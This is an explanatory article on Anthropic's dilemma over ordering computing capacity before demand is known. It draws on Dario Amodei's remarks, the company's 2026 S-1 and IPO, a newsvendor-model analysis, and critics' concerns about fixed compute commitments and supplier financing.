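# Amodei on computing power as Anthropic's deepest business dilemma

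## What Amodei said, and the share sale it was part of

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a briefing at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan that sourcing computing power is "the deepest business dilemma" the company faces. Anthropic has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much its customers will buy. Ordering too much can ruin the company, but if it orders too little it loses sales and research. Anthropic is based in San Francisco and makes Claude, a family of artificial intelligence (AI) models that write software, answer questions and carry out office work. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. Within days of the briefing, it made the largest public share sale on record.

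Amodei spoke with Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, at an event the bank hosted on 13 November, but it is unclear whether he made the remark about computing power in that conversation or at a separate meeting at the bank. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Terms Undecided; Bloomberg Reports Amodei-Dimon Livestream* (2026) had relayed a Bloomberg report that the two would probably talk in New York around lunchtime that day, in a livestream. News coverage of the conversation emphasized other subjects. AFP's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* (2026) quoted Amodei telling Dimon "We're very paranoid" about AI safety, and Dobler's *Amodei zu Dimon* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted the offering to promise less than it delivers.

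Amodei had been making the same point for a year. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reported that in December 2025 he described a "real dilemma" for the whole industry, because data centres can take several years to set up and nobody knows how fast the income from AI will grow. Phillips's *Anthropic’s CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026) quoted Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, as saying on a podcast in May 2026, "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business." Rao added that a company that buys too little cannot serve its customers. On 19 November, the day the shares began trading, Amodei told CNBC that it was difficult to predict how much computing power Anthropic would need, according to a one-line summary relayed by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult*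 (2026).

The setting still matters. Amodei was speaking at a bank as part of a share sale, and a chief executive who worries publicly about overspending may reassure investors who fear it. But Anthropic had already disclosed the same weakness. In a filing of 2 November, quoted in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), the company told investors that its revenue was "primarily consumption-based" and that long-term contracts did not cover much of it.

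### JPMorgan and the sale

JPMorgan was one of the lead underwriters, the banks that buy new shares from a company at a discount and sell them to investors. Anthropic's original registration statement listed Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley ahead of the others. According to a Bloomberg report cited by EconoTimes, JPMorgan's job was to coordinate the promotion and allocation of shares to individual investors in the United States, for whom Anthropic had considered setting aside roughly 15% to 20% of the offering. That would explain why JPMorgan's chief executive interviewed Amodei in a livestream.

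JPMorgan is also a Claude customer, in an industry that Anthropic has courted. Amodei and Dimon first shared a stage on 5 May 2026, at Anthropic's New York briefing on financial services, where the company launched a set of ready-made AI agents for large banks (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei shared a stage for the first time*). JPMorgan therefore had an interest in Anthropic's supply of computing power both as a seller of the company's shares, since Anthropic's largest bills are for computers, and as a user of Claude, which runs on them.

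The sale took a little under six months from first filing to first trade. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 1 June, which let the regulator's staff raise questions before the accounts became public. The next day, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described a mid-August debut as possible. The public version came on 26 October, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it had not decided the number of shares or the price. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results but still left both blank. SEC rules require at least 15 days between the public filing and the start of the road show, the round of presentations to investors. On 10 November, the fifteenth day, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave the terms as 825 million shares at between $70 and $78 each.

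Anthropic was selling about 801 million of those shares and existing holders the remaining 24 million, so about 97% of the proceeds would go to the company, before the banks' fee. The underwriters also had an option on a further 123.75 million shares. Even with that option used in full, a price of $78 would have brought in about $74 billion. In the end Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so it either priced the shares above the range, sold more than planned, or did both. A separate private placement, a sale to selected investors outside the public offering, raised another $26 billion.

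Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT. The company was worth $1.5 trillion at the start of the day (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026) and $1.75 trillion at the close (Huamani, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026).

Anthropic sold shares in large part to pay for computing power. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, said in June that the cost of training models was pushing AI companies like Anthropic to go public, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* (2026). Anthropic has contracted for roughly $900 billion of future purchases and leases, most of it for computing. The $107 billion from the public offering and the private placement together would cover about an eighth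 of that.

Buyers of the shares got little say in how the company spends the money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A special class of stock gives the seven founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. Before ringing the opening bell, Amodei promised to "pace" the training and release of models for as long as safety required, and not to bend to business pressure. That promise bears on the computing dilemma partly because a company that slows down still owes for the capacity it has reserved.

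### What an S-1 must disclose

Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's computing bills comes from its registration statement, known as an S-1. A company must file one, or a close equivalent, before it first sells shares to the American public. The company must describe its business and the risks to it, publish audited accounts, explain how it will use the proceeds, name its directors and main shareholders, and file its material contracts. It must also discuss the large cash payments it already owes under contracts, and this disclosure revealed the scale of Anthropic's commitments.

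An S-1 is better evidence than an interview, because investors can sue the company, its directors and its underwriters over a material misstatement. But the SEC does not judge whether the shares are worth buying, and much of the text is boilerplate that lawyers write to forestall lawsuits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) topic by topic, from the finances and share classes to governance and risk. He complained that the company played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

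SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, had to disclose its large customers when it went public in June 2026. According to its S-1 filing, excerpted in Willison (2026), Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for the use of two computing sites, with a lower fee in May and June 2026. Either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

### Compute, training and inference

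"Compute" is the industry's term for processing capacity, meaning the chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. Companies measure large amounts of it by the power it draws. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Anthropic uses compute mainly for training and inference. In training, the developer produces a model by passing huge amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, while a program gradually changes those numbers until the network predicts and acts well. A large training run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and researchers also run many smaller experiments, most of which never become products. The developer pays for all this before the model brings in any revenue. Inference, which customers pay for, is running a finished model to answer a user. Each answer takes only a little compute,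 but the total rises with every question.

In September 2026 Anthropic's gross margin was above 80% before the cost of training and the share of revenue that it passes to partners such as Amazon, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic tells investors it will be profitable for second straight quarter* (2026). Gross margin is the part of each dollar of sales left after the direct cost of providing the service, so on this measure Anthropic spent less than 20 cents to serve a dollar's worth of answers. This measure makes the business look more profitable than it is, because it leaves out the cost of making the model. Serving existing customers is profitable, and the risk lies in paying for training and in reserving capacity for customers who may not come.

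Much of the same hardware can be used to serve customers or to do research. A company that runs short therefore has to choose between the two, while one with spare chips can at least use some of them for experiments, although these bring in no revenue.

### Why Anthropic rents, and how it earns

Anthropic rents most of its compute, much of it from cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own data centres and rent out their capacity. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade. Money also flows from Amazon to Anthropic, because Amazon offers Claude to its own business customers through a service called Bedrock and is a shareholder in Anthropic. Outsiders estimated in June that Amazon's stake was in the mid-to-high teens in percentage terms.

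Anthropic rents computing power mainly because buying it is so expensive. In June 2026 a group including the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone and the chip company Broadcom set out to raise about $35 billion to supply Anthropic with a little over one gigawatt, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026). Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash and similar holdings before the share sale at $131 billion. At the price of the June deal, all of that would have bought fewer than four gigawatts. When Anthropic rents, outside investors pay for the buildings and chips, and Anthropic pays over the years it uses them.

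The owners of that capital want some assurance in return, commonly a take-or-pay contract, under which the tenant owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity. This moves the risk of weak demand from the data centre's owner to the tenant. Some deals are less strict, such as the SpaceX agreement with its 90-day exit, and a contract's length is a poor guide to how much the tenant would owe if it left.

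Anthropic's own customers have made no promises on that scale. Some pay a monthly subscription for Claude. Many businesses connect their software to the models and pay by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word, so their bills rise and fall with use. In February, Ma (2026) reported Amodei's argument that business customers are steadier than consumers. But by June, Axios noted, some companies were already having second thoughts about their spending on AI and looking into cheaper models.

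This mismatch has led to two opposite criticisms of Anthropic, that it has bought too much computing power and that it has bought too little. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, made the first criticism, pointing out that Anthropic's bills are fixed while its customers can leave at any time, and warning of heavy pressure on margins if demand slows. Users could see evidence for the second in April 2026, when, as Tech Brew (2026) reported, the company was metering use of Claude between 8am and 2pm Eastern time on weekdays, the hours of highest demand. Anthropic could well suffer a shortage and then a glut, because the shortage had already happened, while the glut is a forecast about years for which Anthropic has signed contracts and most of its customers have not.

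## Amodei's view: capacity must be bought before demand is known

A data centre needs land, a power supply and many thousands of chips, and its builders usually want a tenant to sign before they spend the money. Amodei puts the wait at a year or two. By the time the computers run, the company that ordered them may have far more customers than it expected or far fewer, and under a take-or-pay contract it must pay either way.

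Amodei gave his fullest account of the problem on 13 February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Amodei expected AI to become a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for systems that match Nobel Prize winners across many fields, and gave roughly even odds that this would happen within one to three years. Such systems would do work worth trillions of dollars a year, so Patel began by asking why Anthropic was not buying every computer it could get.

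Amodei answered that the revenue could lag well behind the technology. The trillions might take one or two years to arrive, or even five, though he doubted it would be that long. An AI system might find a cure for a disease quickly, for example, but somebody would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it past regulators. He recalled that Covid-19 vaccines took about a year and a half to distribute widely, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the first vaccine. Amodei thought AI would spread through the economy faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. A company buying data centres can be ruined if it misjudges the timing by a couple of years.

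Overestimating demand leaves a fast-growing company with more unused capacity. According to Amodei's figures, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic's revenue was $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. If growth came a year later than planned, a company that had planned to grow by 10% a year would leave about 9% of its capacity unused, while one that had planned for tenfold growth would leave 90% unused.

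The lead time is the weakest part of the argument. In December 2025 Amodei spoke of several years, but by February he spoke of one or two. On 12 November 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion programme of data centres in Texas and New York with the developer Fluidstack, and expected the sites to open throughout 2026. The first would therefore open within months of the announcement, although the planning must have begun earlier. The SpaceX deal was quicker because the computers already existed. But a company can't count on finding a rival with a spare data centre, and one that waits until it is short of computing power has little room to bargain on price.

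### The arithmetic of the February warning

Amodei's example started from annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of about $10 billion at the beginning of 2026. If revenue grew tenfold each year, it would reach $100 billion after one year and $1 trillion after two. A company that trusted the trend could order $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027. Over the five-year term Amodei assumed, the order would total $5 trillion. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, he told Patel, "no hedge on earth" could save the company. The same would be true if growth came a year late, or if it were fivefold instead of tenfold.

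If each dollar of revenue needs the same amount of compute, the share of an order that customers use is actual revenue divided by forecast revenue. When the order is placed n years ahead and revenue grows by a factor of g each year instead of the forecast G, that share is (g/G)ⁿ, so the error compounds with the lead time.

| What revenue does | Share used, order placed one year ahead | Share used, order placed two years ahead |
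|---|---|---|
| Grows tenfold a year, as forecast | 100% | 100% |
| Grows ninefold a year | 90% | 81% |
| Grows fivefold a year | 50% | 25% |
| Grows tenfold a year, but starts a year late | 10% | 10% |

If a company orders capacity one year ahead for tenfold growth, fivefold growth leaves half of it idle. Amodei's example covers two years, from $10 billion to $1 trillion. Over that period, fivefold annual growth produces $250 billion, enough to fill only a quarter of the order. The $800 billion case is close to the ninefold row. A forecast of tenfold growth would be nearly right in that case, but nearly a fifth of the capacity would still be idle.

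If demand grew later than expected, it would still eventually use the capacity the company had bought. At fivefold annual growth, revenue would pass $1 trillion a year about ten months after the end of 2027. But the company could run out of cash before then, because it would owe $1 trillion a year while its annual revenue started at $250 billion. Whether it survived the delay would depend on how much cash it held, who would lend to it, and whether it could delay or cancel the order.

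Amodei also chose a harsh case, in which the company promises all of its forecast revenue to its computer suppliers. Elsewhere in the same interview he described a healthier business that makes $150 billion of revenue on $100 billion of compute. At that ratio, a company expecting $1 trillion of revenue would order about $667 billion of compute. Leaving aside its other costs, it would still make money if revenue were $800 billion, but it would still fail at $250 billion. Amodei called margins "the buffer between buying too much and buying too little", and on these numbers the margin would cover a revenue shortfall of up to a third.

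He concluded that a company in Anthropic's position should have enough computing power to support revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars, not trillions. It would then run some risk of both turning customers away and paying for idle machines. He said Anthropic had bought enough for "pretty strong upside worlds", but not for another full run of tenfold growth.

Patel objected that if the geniuses were really coming, their owner would not have to wait for slow customers, because it could set them to work on AI research or let them start their own companies. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would achieve much more than $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor had bought the trillion. Amodei conceded "some gain" but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. That answer is weaker against Google or Amazon than against a start-up, because both have large profits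 from other businesses and could survive a mistake that would bankrupt Anthropic. The same forecast can therefore justify a larger order from them.

Amodei expected the industry as a whole to spend trillions of dollars. He estimated that it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, that the figure was roughly tripling each year, and that each gigawatt cost $10 billion to $15 billion a year. At that pace the industry would add about 300 gigawatts in 2029, which would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year.

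Anthropic's later plans fit what Amodei said in February. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter issue on the company's data centres, put its capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. Capacity would grow by a factor of about 3.6 in the first year, then 1.9, then 1.6, so the plans do not assume tenfold growth a year. At Amodei's price per gigawatt, 15 gigawatts would cost $150 billion to $225 billion a year.

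### From the DealBook Summit to the stock exchange

Amodei first described the "real dilemma" at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit on 3 December 2025, partly as a criticism of other companies. Bloomberg reported that he suggested some of them were taking too much risk by committing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars or more. In February he more bluntly accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", slang for reckless betting, and said he had the impression that some had not worked through the numbers in a spreadsheet.

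Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, compared those remarks with the capital spending that the largest technology companies planned for 2026: $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet, Google's parent, and up to $135 billion at Meta. The comparison makes Anthropic look more cautious than it was. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon and Google, so some of what they build is for Anthropic, and Amodei said the company was buying an amount comparable to the biggest players.

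Daniela Amodei put the policy more mildly at a Bloomberg technology conference on 4 June 2026. TechCrunch's *Ahead of its IPO, Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei shrugs off doubts* reported her explanation of why Anthropic, unlike OpenAI and Musk's xAI, was not building its own data centres. She said the company wanted to plan for the best outcome without buying more compute than it could productively use. Since nobody could forecast perfectly, it would prefer "a little bit more demand for the product than we're able to serve" to the reverse.

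Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion in May, TechCrunch noted, up from roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025. Growth at exactly tenfold a year would have brought it to about $23 billion by the end of May. Three months earlier, Amodei had warned of what would happen if growth fell to fivefold in a year. Instead, Anthropic had grown fivefold in five months. He had been right that the forecast could be badly wrong, but revenue exceeded it rather than falling short.

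The JPMorgan remark came next, then the CNBC interview on 19 November. 24/7 Wall St. read the interview as a warning for chip makers and data centre operators, whose share prices depend on forecasts of the same demand. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *Anthropic CEO为9000亿美元AI投入承诺辩护* (2026) reported more of Amodei's remarks from that day, probably from the same interview. He defended the roughly $900 billion of commitments, saying that they looked less huge beside the company's cash and annual revenue, and added that Anthropic leaned towards conservative estimates of the compute it would need. Sina's *Anthropic CEO回应9000亿美元AI投入承诺* (2026) reported him saying that the company tried to avoid overestimating demand.

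The cash half of that defence is stronger than the revenue half. Of the $900.9 billion total, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic's cash and similar holdings, together with the money it raised in November, came to about $238 billion, so it could pay the first year's bills even if sales collapsed. Revenue is a less secure comparison because most of the commitments fall in later years, and Amodei says he can't predict later revenue.

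Throughout the year the Amodeis argued that Anthropic must order computing power before it knows the demand, that nobody can forecast demand well, and that ordering too much is more dangerous than ordering too little. They became more open about which error they preferred. In February, when Patel suggested that Anthropic expected profits because it was systematically buying too little, Dario Amodei said "No, no, no" and attributed them to the difficulty of predicting demand. In June Daniela Amodei said a small shortage was the preferable mistake, and in November Dario Amodei said the estimates themselves leaned conservative.

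The scale changed much more. In December and February Amodei was a cautious buyer who worried about other companies' contracts. By November he was answering questions about Anthropic's own, even though the company had run short of capacity in the third quarter. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, also found plans in the October S-1 for Anthropic to set up its own data centres, which it had not been doing in June. A company that owns its buildings pays less rent but bears the whole loss if they stand empty.

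Outside investors have not forced Anthropic to be careful. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, a case study of the company for the research group Epoch AI, Hutcheson (2026) judged that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on how fast leading AI developers add computing power. If Anthropic can raise money for almost any plausible order of computing power, its main protection against ordering too much is its own forecast.

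### The newsvendor model

Operations researchers typically analyze such orders with the newsvendor model. A newspaper seller buys copies in the morning without knowing how many people will want one, and the unsold copies are worthless by night. The model illustrates Anthropic's problem and what the best order depends on, but it is not a description of Anthropic's method.

Let Q be the dollars of compute a company orders and D the dollars of compute its customers turn out to need. Each dollar of compute that customers use brings in r dollars of revenue, and each unused dollar brings in nothing, so the company's profit is r × min(Q, D) − Q.

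Now consider adding one more dollar to the order. It costs a dollar for certain. It earns r dollars if demand exceeds what the company has already ordered, and otherwise nothing, so it is worth buying as long as r × P(D > Q) is greater than 1. The company should stop when the chance that demand exceeds the order has fallen to 1/r. At that point the order is large enough to cover demand with probability

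(r − 1)/r.

If r is 2, the company should order the median forecast, which demand has an even chance of exceeding. A higher r justifies a larger order, because a lost sale then costs more than an idle machine.

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute gives two values for r, 2.08 and 1.72. If r is 2.08, the best order has a 1.08/2.08 chance of covering demand, or about 52%. If r is 1.72, the chance is 0.72/1.72, or about 42%, so a company that orders the best amount should expect to run short more often than not. Neither a shortage nor a glut therefore proves that a company planned badly.

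An example with made-up odds shows why a hopeful forecast is a poor guide. Suppose customers need $10 billion of compute now and will need two, five or ten times as much when new capacity opens, each with a probability of one third. The table gives the profit or loss in billions of dollars. The three middle columns use r = 2.08.

| Order | Demand doubles | Demand grows fivefold | Demand grows tenfold | Average, r = 2.08 | Average, r = 1.72 |
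|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 21.6 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 14.4 |
| $50 billion | −8.4 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 33.2 | 18.8 |
| $100 billion | −58.4 | 4.0 | 108.0 | 17.9 | −2.5 |

The middle order is best at both values of r. Ordering for tenfold growth would be right only if r were above 3, even though tenfold growth is as likely as either alternative. Amodei took a similar position in February, when he said that part of his brain wondered whether revenue would keep growing tenfold but that he could not buy capacity as if it would.

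These percentages could be far off because the ratios 2.08 and 1.72 are averages over all of Anthropic's compute, while the model requires the return on the last dollar ordered, which may be very different. In a shortage, the next server serves customers who are already waiting. Parekh quoted a report in the news site The Information that every server Anthropic switched on sooner to run its products "could be wildly profitable". The last server in an order for 2028 may have no customers at all, or may serve them at lower prices.

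The average also mixes inference with training. In the sketch Amodei gave Patel, $50 billion of inference supports $150 billion of revenue, and another $50 billion goes to training. If only inference counts, r is 3 and the best order has a 67% chance of covering demand. If every dollar of inference also needs a dollar of training, r is 1.5 and the chance falls to 33%. Because the business is the same in both cases, putting one ratio into the formula cannot settle whether Anthropic has ordered too much.

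The model also lets profits and losses offset one another. In the bottom row of the table, a loss of $58.4 billion counts for less than a gain of $108 billion. But a company that can't pay the $58.4 billion goes bankrupt and forfeits the profits of every later year. This is a reason to order less compute. If each dollar of idle compute caused another dollar of such harm, the best probability at r = 2.08 would drop from 52% to about 35%. A fixed penalty per dollar is a crude way to represent bankruptcy. The penalty should rise steeply with the size of the surplus, because a small surplus does almost no lasting damage and a large one can end the company.

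The risk of losing customers permanently is a reason to buy more capacity. The newspaper seller loses one sale to each disappointed reader, but a business that can't get enough of Claude may rebuild its software around another company's model and stay there. If each dollar of unmet need cost a further dollar in future profits, the best probability of having enough capacity at r = 2.08 would rise to about 68%. Amodei claims that business customers are less fickle than consumers, which means they may put up with a few bad months, but those who do leave will be just as slow to come back.

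### Moving spare capacity to training

An AI chip that no customer needs can still be useful for research. Amodei told Patel that a company chooses its total compute in advance and has a target for how to divide it between research and customers, but that the actual division depends on demand.

In Amodei's example, a company pays $100 billion for compute, plans to use half for inference and half for training, and earns $3 in revenue for each dollar of inference. If demand matches the plan, it makes a $50 billion profit. If customers need only $30 billion of inference, revenue is $90 billion and the company loses $10 billion, but its researchers get $70 billion of compute instead of $50 billion. If customers need $70 billion, the company makes a $110 billion profit and its researchers are left with $30 billion of compute. In this account, profit or loss largely reflects whether the company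 underestimated or overestimated demand. That is why Amodei said Anthropic might turn a profit as early as 2026 if revenue grew fast enough, although it had told investors to expect one in 2028.

In the newsvendor model, this gives unused capacity some value. If the company values a dollar of extra research compute at s dollars, each dollar of idle capacity costs it only 1 − s dollars, and the best probability becomes (r − 1)/(r − s). With r = 2.08 and s at 50 cents, it rises from 52% to about 68%. A developer should therefore order more chips if it has good uses for spare ones.

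Amodei described the returns to research compute as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling brings roughly the same improvement. Raising the research budget from $50 billion to $70 billion would therefore bring about 15% of the gain from a tenfold increase. Amodei said each dollar of that extra $20 billion would be worth much less than the dollars before it, and that the company might do better to spend the money on serving customers or hiring engineers. Patel objected that if AI progress is as valuable as Amodei believes, even small gains could be worth a great deal. This is a fair point, but the company would still need cash to pay data centre owners before those gains arrived.

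Moving capacity to training therefore helps most with moderate errors in forecasting demand. In Amodei's sketch, demand for inference can fall a third below plan before the company loses money. In his February example, the company has bought $1 trillion of compute, but its revenue is a year behind forecast, at $100 billion. Customers would need about $33 billion of the compute, leaving $967 billion for research, and the company would be insolvent.

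A company that has ordered too little capacity can also move machines from its researchers to paying customers, which raises profit immediately. But customers pay for Claude partly because it is among the best models available, and Amodei said a developer that stopped training new models would fall behind and lose those customers.

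## The case that Anthropic has bought too much

Sceptics think Anthropic has promised so much money for computers that an ordinary setback could leave it unable to pay. They can think this and still believe that AI is useful and Claude is a good product. They argue that Anthropic's bills are fixed while its income varies, that competition may force its prices down, and that it has no other business to support it through a bad year. They add that its suppliers help to finance it, which can make demand look stronger than it is.

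### Fixed bills and falling prices

The first premise comes from Kahn, and the investment firm inter.capital made the same point. The main cloud contracts support it, since they require Anthropic to make minimum payments to Microsoft, Google and Amazon "regardless of actual usage". *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) quotes that phrase from the S-1.

So far the fixed bills have worked in Anthropic's favour. In the first half of 2025, Zinner noted, the company spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure. A year later it spent 55% of its revenue on them, because revenue had grown faster than the capacity Anthropic had ordered in advance. But fixed bills would hurt the company if sales fell short. If revenue had been a third lower in the first half of 2026, the same bill would have taken more than 80% of it.

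In June, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, considered the second premise in *Anthropic* (2026). Anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own or rented machines, so the developers of these models cannot charge much for access. Rolfes wrote that open-weight models from Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek were closing the gap with Claude on standard tests, and that a lead on such tests has a half-life of six to twelve months. He still expected large customers to stay, because they had built Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, deep into their software and compliance procedures, and because the free models came without comparable support.

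Both sides could find support in Anthropic's third-quarter results. Growth slowed, which Mowshowitz blamed partly on users' dislike of several Claude releases and on the strength of Astra, a rival model from OpenAI. But revenue still rose by about 45% in three months.

Falling prices can hurt a company even when all its machines are busy. In the third quarter Anthropic earned $1.72 for each dollar of compute. If prices fell by 42% and customers used no more than before, revenue would barely cover compute, leaving nothing for salaries. On the same figures, a price cut of about 11% would lower gross margin to 35%, counting all compute as a cost, and Rolfes's bear case begins below that level. If revenue also reached only $150 billion to $200 billion in 2030, he put the company's value at $180 billion to $290 billion, compared with the $965 billion valuation at which investors had just bought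 shares.

Lower prices would also increase use, and Anthropic might be able to cut its own costs as fast as its prices. But Anthropic has long contracts, and if each answer needs half as much compute, customers must ask for twice as many answers to fill the machines it has already ordered.

The third premise is true. As Prior (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's $895 Billion Compute Gamble Casts Shadow Over Imminent $100 Billion IPO*, Anthropic has no other business to fall back on. It does have cash. The offering and the private placement together raised $119.5 billion, Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November. This was more than the first reports suggested, because the underwriters took up their whole option on extra shares. Including what it keeps of that money, Anthropic has roughly $250 billion. This would cover a bad year, but it is little more than half of the $451.6 billion that falls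 due by the end of 2030, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026).

### How suppliers finance Anthropic

In supplier financing, a seller lends money to a customer or buys a stake in it, and the customer spends some of the money with the seller. The seller gains a sale and perhaps a profitable investment. If the customer fails, the seller loses both at once.

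Amazon and Google are the largest cases, owning 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the share sale, stakes worth more than $300 billion at the offer price of $83. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that the same two companies rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell AI that competes with Claude. Seven firms, including existing partners such as Google, bought $26 billion of shares in the private placement. In *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) used the final prospectus to list what each one paid.

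| Supplier | What it provides | Bought at $83 in November | Other stakes and financing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cloud capacity, its own AI chips | Nothing | 14.6% of the company; about $5.2 billion of convertible notes; up to $15 billion more |
| Google | Cloud capacity, its own AI chips | $10 billion | 13.4% of the company, including the November shares; up to $10 billion more |
| Nvidia | Chips in rented data centres | $10 billion | |
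| AMD | Chips | $2.5 billion | Up to $2.5 billion more in share purchases |
| Broadcom | Leased chips | $1 billion | Up to $42 billion of notes to cover rent; guarantees to other lenders |
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity | $1 billion | An earlier shareholding |
| Micron | Memory for AI chips | $1 billion | |
| TSMC Partners | Part of the group that manufactures the chips | $0.5 billion | |

All the shares in the placement are non-voting, and not all of the money was new. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google's purchase cut its previously promised financing by $10 billion, and that AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards an earlier commitment. Anthropic got that $12.5 billion sooner and without conditions, but it can't draw it again.

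Amazon holds convertible notes with $6.2 billion of principal from an older arrangement. These are interest-free loans that convert into shares at about $3.37 each. At the time of the offering, a contractual cap on Amazon's ownership let only about a sixth of the notes convert. The rest would be worth about $128 billion as shares at $83 each, or about $5.2 billion if Anthropic repaid them in cash.

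Anthropic has to record those notes as a debt at their current value, so it reports a loss when its shares become more valuable. This explains the net loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic's Financial Situation May Explain Why Dario Amodei Looks So Terrified*, took that loss as a sign of runaway spending, but Mowshowitz pointed out that cash flow in the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion. Amazon benefited from the rise in value, booking $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter, Fortune reported. A fall in Anthropic's value would therefore reduce the profits of one of its main suppliers.

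Broadcom lends in a more unusual way. It leases chips to an Anthropic subsidiary, and Anthropic can pay the quarterly rent with notes instead of cash, up to a total of $42 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the contracts filed with the S-1 let Anthropic use the notes only for this rent. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter. A dollar of rent deferred for five years would become a debt of about $1.56 at 9%, or about $1.90 at 13%.

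Broadcom also guarantees loans from other lenders. In the $35 billion deal of June, a company set up for the purpose borrowed money, bought Google-designed chips and leased them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees all of that debt except the junior part, about $4.4 billion, which exposes its lenders directly to Anthropic's credit, according to 许's *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (2026). A second deal relies less on Broadcom. Banks planned to raise $60 billion for more chips, including $18 billion of junior debt, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026). Junior debt would make up 30% of that deal, compared with about an eighth of the June deal.

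### Following one dollar

Suppose that Google pays Anthropic a dollar for new shares, and Anthropic uses the dollar to pay part of its Google Cloud bill. Google gets its dollar back as cloud revenue, out of which it has to pay for electricity and wear on the machines, and it keeps the shares. Anthropic has had a dollar's worth of computing without any user of Claude paying for it, and its earlier shareholders own a slightly smaller part of the company. In Broadcom's case, Anthropic pays the rent with a promise instead of cash.

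An investor in Google should therefore be careful about treating that dollar of cloud revenue as evidence that AI is profitable. The loop inflates demand for computers but not for Claude, because Google's purchase of shares adds nothing to Anthropic's revenue.

Suppliers could also inflate Anthropic's sales by buying Claude, as Amazon and Google do for their own use and for resale. Rolfes estimated in June, before the S-1 was public, that the two accounted for 15% to 30% of revenue. Even at the top of that range, 70% came from other customers, and Amazon and Google resold some of what they bought to outside businesses. He also noted that more than 1,000 companies were each paying over $1 million a year, which is hard to explain by accounting between partners.

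Suppliers' investments are still large compared with Anthropic's business. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement in March and Amazon bought about $5 billion under one in April. With the November placement, that makes $41 billion in a year. Anthropic spent roughly $19 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026, but it has barely needed the suppliers' money yet. Mowshowitz calculated in October that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in its history and still had $131 billion, so customers had paid for nearly all of its computing. The circular funding matters for the much larger bills to come, which Anthropic may have to pay with its suppliers' money if sales disappoint.

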